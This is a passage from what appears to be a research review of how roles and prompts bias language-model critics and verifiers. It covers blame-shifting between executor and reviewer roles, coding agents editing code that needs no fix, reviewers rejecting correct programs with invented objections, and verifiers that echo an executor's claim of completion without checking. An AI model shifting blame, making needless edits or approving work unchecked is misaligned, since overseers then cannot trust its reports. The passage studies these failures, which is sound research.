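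Differences in wording could also account for part of the 73%. The short seller's prompt instructs the model to probe for accounting concerns, hidden liabilities and downside risk, while the matching profile only describes the user as weighing covenants, leverage and adverse disclosures heavily. The third condition also restores the sentence telling the model to reason only from the evidence. Using the same description after both "you are" and "the user is" would give a cleaner estimate of the effect of position.

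The result still suggests that a developer who wants a strict check could try telling an otherwise neutral model that the user is worried about false acceptances, instead of telling the model that it is a relentless critic. If the investor results carry over to verifiers, the model would factor that concern into its recommendation, with less effect on how it describes the evidence.

### How far the result applies to verifiers

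The careful analyst's score is a reference point, not a correct answer, so the audit can't show whether the roles made the models worse judges. But the roles did change a score that should have stayed fixed under the instructions, so the models scored inconsistently.

Investors also have more room to disagree than verifiers usually do. Two competent people can read the same annual report and disagree about a company's prospects, but they should normally agree on whether a table contains the number 14. To see whether the effect carries over to other material, Asaad and colleagues ran a smaller test of DeepSeek-V3.1 on government reports, medical trials and court opinions. In each case, the model judged a conclusion that the document, or an expert summary of it, was supposed to support.

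| Material | Number of documents | Roles | Median role effect on evidence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company filings | 3,575 | Five investors | 0.14 |
| Medical trials | 200 | Clinician, payer, patient advocate | 0.114 |
| Government reports | 500 | Fiscal hawk, public-interest analyst, implementation-risk analyst | 0.024 |
| Court opinions | 200 | Judicial clerk, trial practitioner, legal scholar | 0.012 |

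Asaad and colleagues attribute the smaller effects to how much room each kind of document leaves for interpretation. That is plausible, and it would mean that roles matter least for the most clear-cut claims. However, the roles changed along with the documents. Unlike a short seller, who stands to gain from bad news, a judicial clerk has no obvious interest in whether an opinion's reasoning supports its holding. The role of a hostile appellate lawyer might have moved the scores for court opinions much further.

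A role can have a large effect even when the conclusion has a reference answer, as it did with the medical trials. Turning the role into a user profile reduced that effect by a median of only 11%. The 73% reduction for short sellers may therefore not apply to tasks that resemble checking scientific claims.

The strong effects in the main audit are unlikely to be due to chance. Asaad and colleagues report no repeated runs, but random variation tends to average out over 3,575 filings, and it would not push nearly every model in the same direction. When they hid the companies' identities in a further check, at least 97% of the role effect remained, so the roles probably did not work mainly by making the models recall what they had learned about particular companies.

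### The author and the auditor of a failure

A verifier often has to explain a failure as well as detect it. If a program times out, the fault may lie in the code or in a slow server. In psychology, actor-observer asymmetry is a tendency to blame circumstances for one's own failures and to blame other people for theirs. In *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a role produces the same asymmetry in language models.

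The Ambiguous Failure Benchmark contains 200 short records of failed tasks. GPT-5.1 wrote the records, with instructions to leave the cause of each failure debatable. Half involve a human user and an AI agent, and half involve two agents, one planning and one executing. In one record, an agent is asked to clean up a file with dead imports and unused functions. It deletes 12 lines and updates no tests. The request may have been too vague, or the agent may have been careless in not asking what "clean up" meant.

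Each model judged every record twice, once as the agent that had done the work and once as a reviewer of another agent's work, with the role set by the system prompt. Each time, it had to choose between an internal cause, meaning the agent's own fault, and an external one. The table counts the records, out of 100 in each setting, on which the model's answer changed with the role. "Expected" means the model blamed the agent only when it was the reviewer, and "reverse" means it did so only when it was the agent.

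| Model | User and agent: expected | User and agent: reverse | Two agents: expected | Two agents: reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 5 | 1 | 23 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 22 | 1 | 23 | 10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 17 | 1 | 23 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 13 | 2 | 31 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 29 | 4 | 29 | 3 |
| QwQ-32B | 18 | 3 | 25 | 4 |

The overall rate of change ranged from 6% for GPT-5.1 in the first setting to 39% for DeepSeek-V3.2 in the second. These rates alone are weak evidence that the role caused the changes, because Li and colleagues don't report running identical prompts twice to measure how often answers change by chance. Chance changes could be common on this benchmark, which consists of records chosen for their ambiguity. If a model is equally likely to give either of two answers about a record, two identical prompts will produce different answers half the time.

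Setting the randomness of the output to zero does not fully remove variation between runs. Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) saw this in *Bias Runs Deep*, an early study of personas, so they averaged three runs of each prompt. They tested ChatGPT-3.5 and other models of that period, whose accuracy on reasoning questions often fell when they took on social identities such as a religious or physically disabled person. Those models are long out of date and the identities were not epistemic roles, but averaging several runs is still sensible.

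The direction of the changes is much stronger evidence than their number, because random changes would be equally likely in both directions if the role had no effect. Across the six models and both settings, there were 258 changes in the expected direction and 45 in the opposite direction. A sign test on the published counts gives p < 0.05 in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and setting, the exception being GPT-5.1 on records with a human user. The models blamed the agent for 58% of failures when they were in the agent's role and for 76% when they were in the reviewer's role.

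The prompts caused that 18-point difference, but it's less clear which part of them did. The reviewer prompt changed both the model's title and whether the work was presented as its own. A model may judge work less strictly when told the work is its own, or the word "reviewer" may make it look for faults. A third prompt could separate these explanations by presenting the work as another agent's and asking for the cause without calling the model a reviewer.

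The result is also compatible with a threshold shift, in which the model assesses the evidence the same way in both roles but needs less of it to blame the agent when acting as reviewer. Forced choices about ambiguous cases can't rule this out. They also exaggerate how often a role would change the diagnosis of ordinary failures, many of which have an obvious cause.

### When the cause of a failure is known

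Li and colleagues built a second test in which the diagnosis has a correct answer. A small model answered questions about financial reports (the FinQA dataset) or databases (Spider), given evidence from an automatic search. A wrong answer counted as an external failure if the search had missed necessary evidence, and as an internal failure if the evidence was sufficient. The third possible diagnosis was that the answer was correct.

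The study compared a plain request for a diagnosis with two role prompts, a defensive executor and a critical observer. In the table, a flip means that the diagnosis changed when only the role was changed.

| Model | Dataset | Accuracy, plain request | Accuracy, role prompts | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | FinQA | 53.1% | 54.9% | 18.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | FinQA | 49.8% | 52.9% | 20.1% |
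| GLM-4.6 | FinQA | 43.7% | 43.1% | 52.7% |
| QwQ-32B | Spider | 33.8% | 34.8% | 26.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Spider | 47.7% | 55.6% | 25.0% |
| GLM-4.6 | Spider | 35.1% | 34.2% | 32.3% |

The roles changed many diagnoses but barely lowered accuracy, which rose in four of the six rows. A role can therefore make a model inconsistent without making it less accurate on average. Li and colleagues give a single accuracy figure for the two roles combined, so one role may still have been much worse than the other. The word "defensive" is also an instruction about how to behave, so some of the changed diagnoses result from the executor following it.

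The models were already poor at the task, so the roles could not lower their accuracy much. In the published test sets, 42% of the FinQA cases are internal failures and 65% of the Spider cases are correct answers. If Li and colleagues scored every case, a program that always gave the most common diagnosis in each set would have nearly matched GLM-4.6 on FinQA and beaten every model on Spider.

### Training a model out of the asymmetry

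Li and colleagues propose a remedy called ReTAS (reasoning via thesis, antithesis and synthesis). The model first states the reaction that its role suggests, such as an executor's complaint that the evidence was incomplete. It then checks that reaction against the evidence and finally gives a diagnosis, which should be the same whichever role it started from.

To teach this pattern, Li and colleagues had GPT-5.1 write two worked examples for each training question. One began in the role of a defensive actor and the other in the role of a critical reviewer, but both had to end with the verified diagnosis. The researchers first trained Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, to imitate these examples. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes eight attempts at each question and is trained towards those that score better than the rest. Each attempt's reward was R₁ +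 2R₂ + 4R₃, where R₁ rewards the correct format, R₂ the correct diagnosis and R₃ the correct answer to the original question.

The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B. Blame-shifting is the share of cases in which the executor blames the evidence and the observer blames the executor.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | FinQA accuracy | FinQA blame-shifting | Spider accuracy | Spider blame-shifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
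| Role prompts | 50.0% | 22.7% | 35.4% | 22.2% |
| Three steps by prompt alone | 57.6% | 14.1% | 45.8% | 15.6% |
| Full ReTAS training | 71.2% | 5.4% | 61.4% | 10.2% |

The reward for correct diagnoses seems to matter a great deal. When Li and colleagues removed it, blame-shifting rose to 16.8% on FinQA and 27.2% on Spider, and the Spider rate was higher than the untrained model's. The full training also reduced the asymmetry on the Ambiguous Failure Benchmark, which was not used in training. In records with two agents, the expected changes fell from 29 to 11 in 100.

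It's less clear that the three steps caused the improvement. ReTAS was trained on thousands of correctly labelled diagnoses on the same kinds of question, and the untrained models were not. A model trained on the same labels with ordinary reasoning might have improved as much, but Li and colleagues didn't include one. The version in the middle row of the table is a fairer test of the method because it involves no training. Its accuracy rose by 7.6 and 10.4 points, but it also had more chance to reason before answering.

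Even after training, ReTAS changed its diagnosis when its role changed in 12.4% of FinQA cases and 21.9% of Spider cases. Its accuracy on Spider was 61.4%, lower than the 65% it would have scored by always answering "correct", though that strategy would find no faults.

### Reading for a side

Motivated reasoning means interpreting facts and arguments in a way that favours a conclusion one already wants. An advocate's role supplies such a conclusion. In *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025) asked models to summarize 200 decisions of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court as a judge, a prosecutor or an attorney for one of the parties. Another model compared the summaries by OpenAI's o1 with neutral ones from a law blog and gave each o1 summary a bias score from 0 to 10, based on what that summary left out.

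The judge's summaries averaged 6.48, the prosecutor's 0.15 higher and the attorneys' about 0.5 higher. The defence attorney's summaries were twice as long as those written with no role (670 words against 337), but the extra length evidently didn't make them more balanced, since they contained more bias by this measure.

Cho and colleagues generated each o1 summary three times and found no significant difference between the repeats. This is expected however noisy the model is, because nothing distinguishes a first run from a third. The variation left after allowing for role and case is a better measure of the noise. Its standard deviation was 0.73, larger than any of the role differences, so a single summary is weak evidence of the role that produced it. But averaged over all the cases, the attorneys' differences from the judge are more than eight times their standard errors.

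These prompts changed the task as well as the role. The defence attorney had to summarize arguments that supported the client and rebut the likely replies, so a one-sided summary was the correct response. But if a judge sees only an advocate's or critic's report and not the documents themselves, the role can bias the verdict even if the judge weighs the report perfectly.

A political persona can have a similar effect without any order to take sides. *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (2026) used gpt-oss-20b to simulate 791 Spanish citizens, each with a profile of values. The personas judged posts from X, shown either anonymously or under the name of a party leader: Pedro Sánchez of the Socialists, Alberto Núñez Feijóo of the conservative People's Party, or Santiago Abascal of the far-right Vox.

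Left-leaning personas marked the same posts down least when they were attributed to Sánchez and most when they were attributed to Abascal. Right-leaning personas marked them down least for Feijóo and most for Sánchez. The prompt that asked for the judgment didn't include the persona's left-right position. A general change in strictness can't explain this pattern, because the same persona was harsher or milder depending on the name. But the personas were reacting to political messages, where the speaker's identity can be a fair consideration, unlike when judging the output of a calculation.

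*Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a seemingly contrary result for models without a persona. It repeated four studies of political opinion on ten models; the original studies involved 8,558 people. In one of the original studies, people read about an energy law. Those who expected to have to justify their party affiliation followed their party more closely. Others expected to have to justify their opinion, which was meant to encourage accuracy.

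Pate and colleagues checked whether the models' support for each policy rose and fell across the conditions as people's had. Only 3 of the 22 correlations they could calculate were significant, and the highest was 0.53, where 1 would mean models and people ranked the conditions identically. Many models also declined to answer, and whether they did often depended on the condition. Only three of the ten gave enough answers in all four studies.

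The two sets of findings can both be right. A model with no party has no loyalty for a reminder to invoke, but a persona or an advocate's role gives it a side. Pate and colleagues similarly suggest that a model's motivations may depend heavily on its persona. Their measure also captures only whether models respond as people do, so a model could respond strongly to the cues in an unhuman way and still score near zero.

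One of their additional tests complicates this explanation. They gave some models full demographic profiles, including party and ideology, and repeated a study of attitudes to fracking and carbon nanotubes. The answers changed but still did not follow the human pattern, with every correlation below 0.24. That study varied scientific information and attempts to discredit it, not which party supported a policy, so party identity may have had little bearing on the differences between conditions. It also had only 12 conditions, too few to reliably detect a moderate correlation. In the version without profiles, even GPT-4o mini's correlation of 0.50 was not statistically significant.

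For critics and verifiers, the persona experiments are the closer comparison, because a critic's role also indicates which conclusion to favour. The replication study gives reason not to assume that a role will affect a model as it would affect a person. It also found that, even without a role, a model's opinion can depart from its own assessment of the arguments. Two of the studies asked for ratings of the arguments on each side as well as an opinion. People's average opinions correlated with their average ratings at 0.79 and 0.90, compared with 0.53 and 0.39 for GPT-4o mini. Asking the model to give its reasoning first raised its correlations to 0.79 and 0.65.

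## Critics that find faults in correct work

The role of critic indicates which conclusion the model should favour and that its output should be a list of faults. When the work has no faults, the model must either return an empty list or list something that isn't a fault.

Suppose a program is required to return the largest number in a list, and it does. A model asked to criticize the program could object that it crashes on an empty list, fails if one entry is text, or is slow on very long lists. The requirement mentions none of these cases. Few requirements cover every case, so a critic can nearly always find objections like these.

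Objections invented at random make a judge reject equal shares of the good and bad programs it would otherwise have accepted, which lowers d′. A stricter threshold should make it reject a larger share of the bad ones than of the good ones.

### When there is nothing to fix

Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, tested whether models leave code alone when it needs no fix. They gave coding agents, which can read, run and edit a program's files, 200 bug reports for which they had already applied the developers' own fix. The agents should therefore have left the code alone, apart from tests and comments. Across five models, the agents edited it in 35% to 65% of cases. In a similar test in *Confident and Wrong* (2026), with 50 runs per model, the models edited correct code in 60% to 90% of runs.

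Gloaguen and colleagues then varied the instruction. The table shows how often two of the agents correctly left the code alone.

| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Bug report only | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to address the report | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or report that it is absent | 80.5% | 88.5% |

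The two instructions to reproduce the bug are the most informative pair. Sonnet found that the bug was already gone in 79.5% of tasks under one and 81.0% under the other, but it left the code alone much more often when the instruction allowed for the possibility that the bug was absent. More reasoning made little difference. GPT-5.4 mini left the code alone in 61.5% of tasks at its lowest reasoning setting and 65.8% at its highest.

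These agents were repairing code rather than criticizing it, and some of their edits simply followed an instruction to fix something. The bug report also gave them reason to believe there was a bug. Still, a critic that finds nothing wrong is in much the same position as an agent that finds the bug is gone.

Telling agents that they may report a bug as absent can also lead them to leave more faulty code alone. Gloaguen and colleagues also prepared 150 tasks in which a weaker model's faulty fix was in place. Given only the bug report, Sonnet wrongly left the code alone in 70.7% of these tasks, and GPT-5.4 mini did so in 77.3%. When the agents were also told that they could report the bug as absent, the rates rose to 81.3% and 93.6%. Under both instructions, the agents left faulty code alone at least as often as correct code. This comparison is rough because the faulty fixes came from harder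 tasks, but it suggests that the agents had little ability to tell a correct fix from a faulty one.

### Five models and three prompts

*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) reports the most direct test of reviewers. It used more than 700 short Python tasks from the HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs collections, each with a written requirement, a correct program and a buggy program. Five models judged whether each program met its requirement, without running it.

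Each model judged the programs under three prompts. The shortest asked only for a yes or no, another also asked for a brief explanation, and the longest also asked for an explanation and a corrected program if the answer was no. Each cell of the table gives the percentage of correct programs that the model rejected, followed by the percentage of buggy programs that it accepted.

| Model and collection | Verdict only | Verdict and explanation | Verdict, explanation and fix |
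|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, HumanEval | 26.2 / 2.4 | 58.5 / 0.0 | 73.2 / 0.0 |
| GPT-4o, MBPP | 35.9 / 3.7 | 74.1 / 0.0 | 87.9 / near 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, HumanEval | 25.6 / 8.5 | 23.2 / 7.3 | 34.1 / 5.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, MBPP | 34.7 / 10.3 | 35.1 / 11.1 | 39.6 / 7.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, HumanEval | 26.2 / 2.4 | 34.1 / 1.2 | 36.0 / 0.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, MBPP | 58.5 / 6.6 | 55.7 / 6.9 | 62.3 / 5.4 |
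| Llama-3.1-8B, HumanEval | 57.3 / 17.1 | 86.6 / 6.7 | 84.1 / 6.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MBPP | 74.7 / 3.6 | 91.9 / 0.4 | 88.2 / 1.9 |
| Mistral Small 3.1, HumanEval | 35.9 / 6.7 | 31.1 / 14.6 | 48.8 / 4.9 |
| Mistral Small 3.1, MBPP | 60.9 / 5.3 | 47.8 / 7.1 | 74.3 / 4.3 |

QuixBugs has only 40 tasks, so its figures are noisier. GPT-4o's false rejection rate there rose from 35% under the shortest prompt to 60% under the longest. Mistral Small rejected 40% of the correct programs and accepted 40% of the buggy ones under the shortest prompt.

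All five models rejected more correct programs under the longest prompt than under the shortest, on all three collections. Asking for an explanation alone had no consistent effect, raising false rejections in eight of the fifteen combinations of model and collection, lowering them in six and leaving one unchanged. This difference is what a demand for faults would produce, because a model can explain why a correct program is right but has nothing in it to fix.

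The size of the effect is less certain for some models. Jin and Chen report a second set of results for the longest prompt, apparently from a new run, as the baseline for their remedy. Results for GPT-4o, Llama and Mistral Small on HumanEval and MBPP were similar to those in the original run. Claude's false rejection rate on HumanEval was 46.0% instead of 36.0%. Gemini's rates were 25.0% on HumanEval, 30.1% on MBPP and 20.0% on QuixBugs, all lower than under the shortest prompt in the original run. The evidence that asking for a fix made Gemini stricter is therefore weak.

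For GPT-4o, the longest prompt was a poor tradeoff in most settings. On HumanEval, it eliminated 4 false acceptances but added 77 false rejections. If correct and incorrect programs are equally common, the prompt is worth using there only when a false acceptance does more than 19 times as much harm as a false rejection.

### Stricter or merely more random

False acceptances help distinguish a stricter threshold from random objections. Under the shortest prompt, GPT-4o accepted 19 buggy MBPP programs. When it also had to explain its verdict, it accepted about 60% fewer correct programs. If the additional rejections had been random, it would still have accepted about 8 of the 19 buggy programs. It accepted none, so the additional rejections were not random. They are consistent with a much stricter threshold, though d′ can't be calculated without any false acceptances.

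Llama, by contrast, accepted far fewer programs of both kinds when the prompt on HumanEval changed from the shortest to the longest. Its acceptance rate fell to 37% of its previous level for correct programs and 36% for buggy ones. Under the longest prompt, it accepted 10 buggy programs on HumanEval and 10 on MBPP. It would be expected to accept about 10 and 9 if its new objections were random, and about 6 and 5 if its threshold had shifted with no loss of d′. These counts are too small to be conclusive, but they suggest that some of Llama's new objections had little to do with the code. Claude's d′ on MBPP was 1.29 under both prompts, which fits a small threshold shift.

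Models vary widely in how often they find faults that aren't there. *A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2026) tested models on 15 correct database queries. DeepSeek-R1 70B flagged 47% of them as defective, Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged 33%, and o3-mini flagged none. With so few queries, the differences between models were not statistically significant.

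### What the mistaken objections were

Jin and Chen sorted the explanations for 4,190 false rejections by their main objection. Four kinds accounted for 87.2%.

| Objection | Share of false rejections |
|---|---|
| The algorithm is wrong or lacks a step, often with no example of a failure | 48.2% |
| The code fails a requirement that nobody stated | 14.1% |
| The code mishandles a boundary, such as using < instead of ≤ | 13.2% |
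| The code fails a requirement that the model misread | 11.7% |

The most common mistake was to call correct logic incorrect, which may reflect an inability to follow the code as much as a tendency to find fault with it. About one false rejection in seven cited an unstated requirement, as in the example that began this section. Complaints about speed, style and numerical precision were rare, as were warnings about speculative crashes, which belong to the remaining 12.8%.

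Some of these rejections may also have been right. Jin and Chen note that a requirement can have more than one plausible reading, and that the benchmark's solution might follow only one. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) examined cases in which models rejected code that passed its tests. In a few, the code was wrong and the tests had missed the error. Such cases inflate the false rejection rate under every prompt, but they can't easily explain why the rate differs between prompts, because each prompt was used on the same programs.

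The explanations for correct rejections were also doubtful. When a model rightly rejected a buggy program under the longest prompt, its explanation matched the recorded symptom in at least 91% of cases for every model and collection, but it matched the recorded type of bug in only 38% to 75%. The lower figures probably understate how often the models found the bug. In Jin and Chen's example of a mismatch, a loop stops when a number reaches 12 instead of 0. The model identified that condition as the problem but called it missing logic, while the benchmark labels it a wrong value.

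### What the three prompts can show

These prompts ask for the verdict before the explanation, so the explanation itself can't have caused the verdict. But the request for an explanation or a fix could have caused it, because that request was already in the prompt when the model wrote "no". In the longest prompt, two of the three steps apply only if the answer is no, which may suggest that "no" is the expected answer.

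GPT-4o's occasional contradictions are consistent with this. Jin and Chen found that its explanation contradicted its verdict in 61 of the more than 2,800 replies that included an explanation. In 93% of those 61, GPT-4o rejected the program and then argued that it was correct. In 88% of Gemini's 147 contradictions, the model instead accepted the program and then described defects in it. Both models might have given different verdicts in these replies if they had written the explanation first.

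An earlier version of the study, Jin and Chen's (2025) *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, partly supports this. It tested two prompts that no longer asked for a fix and put the analysis before the verdict. One had the model list the obligations in the requirement and check each one. The other had it describe what the program should do and what it does, then compare the two. Across three models and three collections, these prompts raised the acceptance of correct programs in 14 of 18 comparisons with a verdict-only prompt and lowered it in 3. GPT-4o's acceptance rate on HumanEval rose from 52.4% to 72.0% with the first prompt and to 85.4% with the second. But this version tested no buggy programs, so the prompts may just have made the models more lenient.

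Jin and Chen's study can't isolate the effect of giving the model a role, because no two of its prompts differ only in the role. The system message in the longest prompt calls the model a senior software engineer specializing in code review and requirement conformance. Jin and Chen give the full wording of only that prompt, but they describe the three prompts as sharing a framework and differing only in the output they request. This implies that all three included the role. If so, the role was constant and can't explain the differences in their results. If only the longest prompt included it, the role and the request for a fix changed together, so their effects can't be separated.

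Jin and Chen also warn that a prompt may imply a different standard of review. A model asked for explanations and repairs might infer that code should follow best practice as well as meet the stated requirement, but the benchmark scores only the stated requirement. The models rarely complained about speed or style, which is evidence against the simplest version of this explanation, but they may still have taken the prompt as a request for more robust code.

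Each prompt also had only one wording, and wording seems to matter. With a verdict-only prompt, GPT-4o accepted 52.4% of correct HumanEval programs in the 2025 study and 73.8% in the 2026 study. The cause of this 21-point gap is unclear, but the gap is larger than the effect of the longest prompt on Claude or Gemini. The models are dated, though Gloaguen and colleagues found that more recent models made needless edits.

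### Running the proposed fix

An objection to a program can often be tested by running the code. When a model rejects a program and proposes a fix, Jin and Chen's filter runs the original and the fixed version on the benchmark's own tests and on additional tests that GPT-4o writes from the requirement. It then uses the results to revise the verdict.

| Original program | Proposed fix | Final verdict |
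|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes and behaves the same | Accept, because the fix was unnecessary |
| Passes | Fails | Accept, because the fix broke the program |
| Fails | Passes | Reject, because the fix repaired a real fault |
| Fails | Fails | Fall back on the benchmark's tests and let the model judge again, up to twice; if that settles nothing, keep the rejection |

Averaged over the five models, the filter reduced false rejections from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval, from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP and from 51.0% to 24.0% on QuixBugs. False acceptances rose by at most 2.5 percentage points for any model and collection. Some increase is expected, because a buggy program can pass tests that don't trigger its bug.

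These results probably overstate how well the filter would work in practice, because it used the benchmark's own tests. People use those tests to decide whether a program is correct, so a developer who had them could run them and would not need the critic. A harder trial would give the filter only the generated tests, which may themselves be faulty. Correct programs should pass the benchmark's tests, so many of the remaining false rejections probably come from programs failing generated tests, perhaps because GPT-4o had also added unstated requirements to those tests. Other false rejections may come from replies with no usable fix.

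Jin and Chen suggest making the critic cite the clause that the code violates and supply an input for which the code fails. This idea may extend to work that can't be run. For example, a critic of a scientific claim could have to quote the sentence that contradicts it. That wouldn't prevent false objections, but it would make them easier to detect.

### Critics trained for the job

A developer can train a model as a critic, rather than filter a general model's objections. OpenAI did this in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). Its critics caught more bugs in code than paid human reviewers did, but they also reported bugs that did not exist. Teams of a person and a critic reported fewer imaginary bugs than the critic alone.

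OpenAI has since trained a dedicated code reviewer as part of two coding models, GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. This reviewer can explore the whole code repository and run code. OpenAI reports that these abilities improve both recall, the share of real faults that the reviewer finds, and precision, the share of its reported faults that are real. Changing only how readily the reviewer reports faults would normally raise one and lower the other, so a gain in both suggests better judgement, probably because the reviewer has more evidence. A model that can see only a short extract must guess how the rest of the program behaves, and a wrong guess can lead it to report a fault that does not exist.

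*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) reports that the model reviews every code change proposed inside OpenAI and that more than 80% of developers' reactions are positive. This suggests that developers find the reviews useful, but it doesn't measure the false rejection rate. Developers may react mainly to comments that help them, and they can't react to a fault that the model missed.

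### When the reviewer changes

Since 2023, researchers have disagreed about whether a model can improve its own answers by criticizing them. *Self-Refine* reported gains from repeated feedback and revision. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al.) found that without outside feedback, self-correction did not improve reasoning and often made it worse. Tyen and colleagues attributed the problem to models' difficulty in finding reasoning errors, since models could correct the errors when told where they were.

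Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, found a case in which detecting errors was not the main problem. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempted 100 olympiad mathematics problems once each and got 52 right. Three models then accepted or rejected each solution without seeing the reference answers: Gemini itself, gpt-oss-20b, and the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, which could solve almost none of the problems. Gemini revised each rejected solution once after seeing the reviewer's criticism.

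| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers repaired | Correct answers spoiled | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41 of 48 | 18 of 52 | 9 | 3 | 58% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27 of 48 | 1 of 52 | 12 | 0 | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 of 48 | 0 of 52 | 0 | 0 | 52% |

When Gemini reviewed its own answers, it caught the most errors but rejected more than a third of the correct answers. Gpt-oss-20b was more lenient and better at telling right answers from wrong (its d′ was 2.2, compared with about 1.4 for Gemini). Its reviews raised accuracy by 12 points, a statistically significant gain. Gemini's 6-point gain was not significant, and neither was the difference between the two final accuracies.

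One of the spoiled answers was to a geometry problem that Gemini had originally solved correctly, with an answer of 17. As reviewer, Gemini objected that 17 sets of three points need not produce 17 distinct circles, citing the nine-point circle, which passes through nine notable points of a triangle. The objection was plausible but wrong, and Gemini accepted it and changed the answer to 7.

The false rejections did little damage only because Gemini usually kept its original answer. It changed its answer after 3 of the 18 false rejections, and all 3 new answers were wrong. If it had replaced all 18 correct answers with wrong ones and still corrected the same 9 wrong answers, its final accuracy would have been 43%, below the 52% it achieved with no reviewer. A critic can therefore appear safe when the model receiving its criticism does not act on it.

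Tanveer attributes the differences to the reviewers' capability, but they also came from different model families, and only Gemini was judging its own work. A reviewer of Gemini's ability from another family might have made fewer false rejections. Every reviewer also saw only the last 2,000 characters of each solution, which may have made sound arguments look incomplete. Tanveer presents the study as a pilot, and 100 problems with one solver are not enough to establish a general rule. Because every model was given the reviewer's role, the study shows how results vary with the model in that role but does not measure the effect of the role itself.

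### Software errors that look like rejections

Part of gpt-oss-20b's leniency came from the software. A usage limit cut off 16% of its reviews, and Tanveer counted every unreadable review as an acceptance. Other systems count unreadable reviews as rejections, which can make a verifier look strict when it has given no verdict.

Critics found faults in correct work in a system that Xu, Zheng and Han (2026) built for *VIVA LA VIDA*. The system searched for a proof for an open problem about how much of a two-way conversation an adversary can erase before the receiver loses the message. When it claimed to have a proof, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reviewed the proof, and all three had to approve. If a reviewer returned an error or an unreadable reply, the software recorded "not approved".

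Over three runs, 12 proofs reached the reviewers and none was approved. Of the 36 reviews in the log, 33 were not approvals, and 10 of those were technical failures, all involving Claude. In eight, the software could not parse anything in Claude's reply, and the other two ended in an error from the API the software used to call the model. Each failure affected a different proof, so 10 of the 12 proofs could not have passed even if they had been perfect. The runs otherwise finished normally, so nothing alerted the operators.

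The other 23 non-approvals were genuine judgements, and they may well have been correct, since the problem remains open. Gemini approved three proofs that GPT rejected, so a system that relied on Gemini alone would have announced a solution three times. Xu and colleagues suggest recording failures to answer separately from rejections and alerting the operator to those failures, but they don't recommend letting unchecked proofs through.

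The rejections also affected the library of useful results that the system kept for later attempts, because it took results from reviews as well as proofs. Of the 93 results it added, 24 came from criticisms of rejected proofs. One review pointed out that a proof's own equation gives 4/9, not the 5/8 the proof claimed. The system stored this correction as a standalone result, without recording that it came from a refutation. Of the answers that later attempts received from the library, 11.8% cited at least one result of this kind. Xu and colleagues did not test whether this harmed the later proofs.

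The way software counts truncated replies could also distort a comparison between roles. A critic tends to write more than a model that gives only a verdict, so it may reach a length limit more often. If the software counts truncated replies as rejections, the critic role will appear stricter even when it has changed no judgement. If the software counts them as acceptances, as Tanveer's did, the role will appear more lenient.

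## Verifiers that approve without checking

A model can write what looks like a full verification, with a summary of the work, a tick beside each requirement and a verdict, without examining the evidence that would show whether the work is correct. Suppose a program must delete customers' records after 90 days, and its author reports having set that limit. A verifier that reads only the report and replies "90-day limit confirmed" has not checked the limit, because it hasn't opened the settings file, where the value might be 900.

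How to fix a false acceptance depends on its cause. A stricter instruction may help a verifier that looks at the right evidence but sets too low a standard, though it is less likely to help one that never looks at the evidence. If the verifier has no access to the evidence, a stricter instruction can only make it reject more work, whether good or bad.

### Approvals in TeamBench

In TeamBench, Kim and colleagues told each Verifier to check every requirement and to pass a submission only if it met all of them. The Verifier could read the Executor's test logs but could not run code. Verifiers still approved 49.4% of the submissions that failed the automatic grader, and rejected only 6.6% of those that passed.

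These rates pool three models that failed in different ways. The table breaks down the 1,083 verdicts by the model that acted as Verifier and gives d′ and c, calculated from the counts.

| Verifier | Good submissions approved | Bad submissions approved | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 117 of 121 (97%) | 157 of 432 (36%) | 2.19 | −0.74 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98 of 98 (100%) | 140 of 233 (60%) | no finite value | no finite value |
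| Gemini 3 Flash | 70 of 86 (81%) | 87 of 113 (77%) | 0.15 | −0.82 |

GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini had similarly lenient thresholds, but GPT-5.4 mini could tell good submissions from bad ones and Gemini hardly could. With a higher threshold, GPT-5.4 mini would have avoided many of its false acceptances and rejected only modestly more good submissions. Gemini would have rejected good and bad submissions at nearly the same rate. Because most submissions in the pool were bad, most approvals (384 of 669) went to submissions that had failed.

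Kim and colleagues found three recurring patterns in those 384 cases. In an optimistic verdict, the Verifier approves the submission without inspecting the Executor's evidence. In an echo verdict, it repeats the Executor's claim that the work is complete without checking the work against the requirements. In the third pattern, the Verifier tries to edit the code instead of judging it. Optimistic verdicts were most common with Haiku and echo verdicts with Gemini. Echoing would explain Gemini's low d′, because an Executor reports that it has finished whether or not its work is correct.

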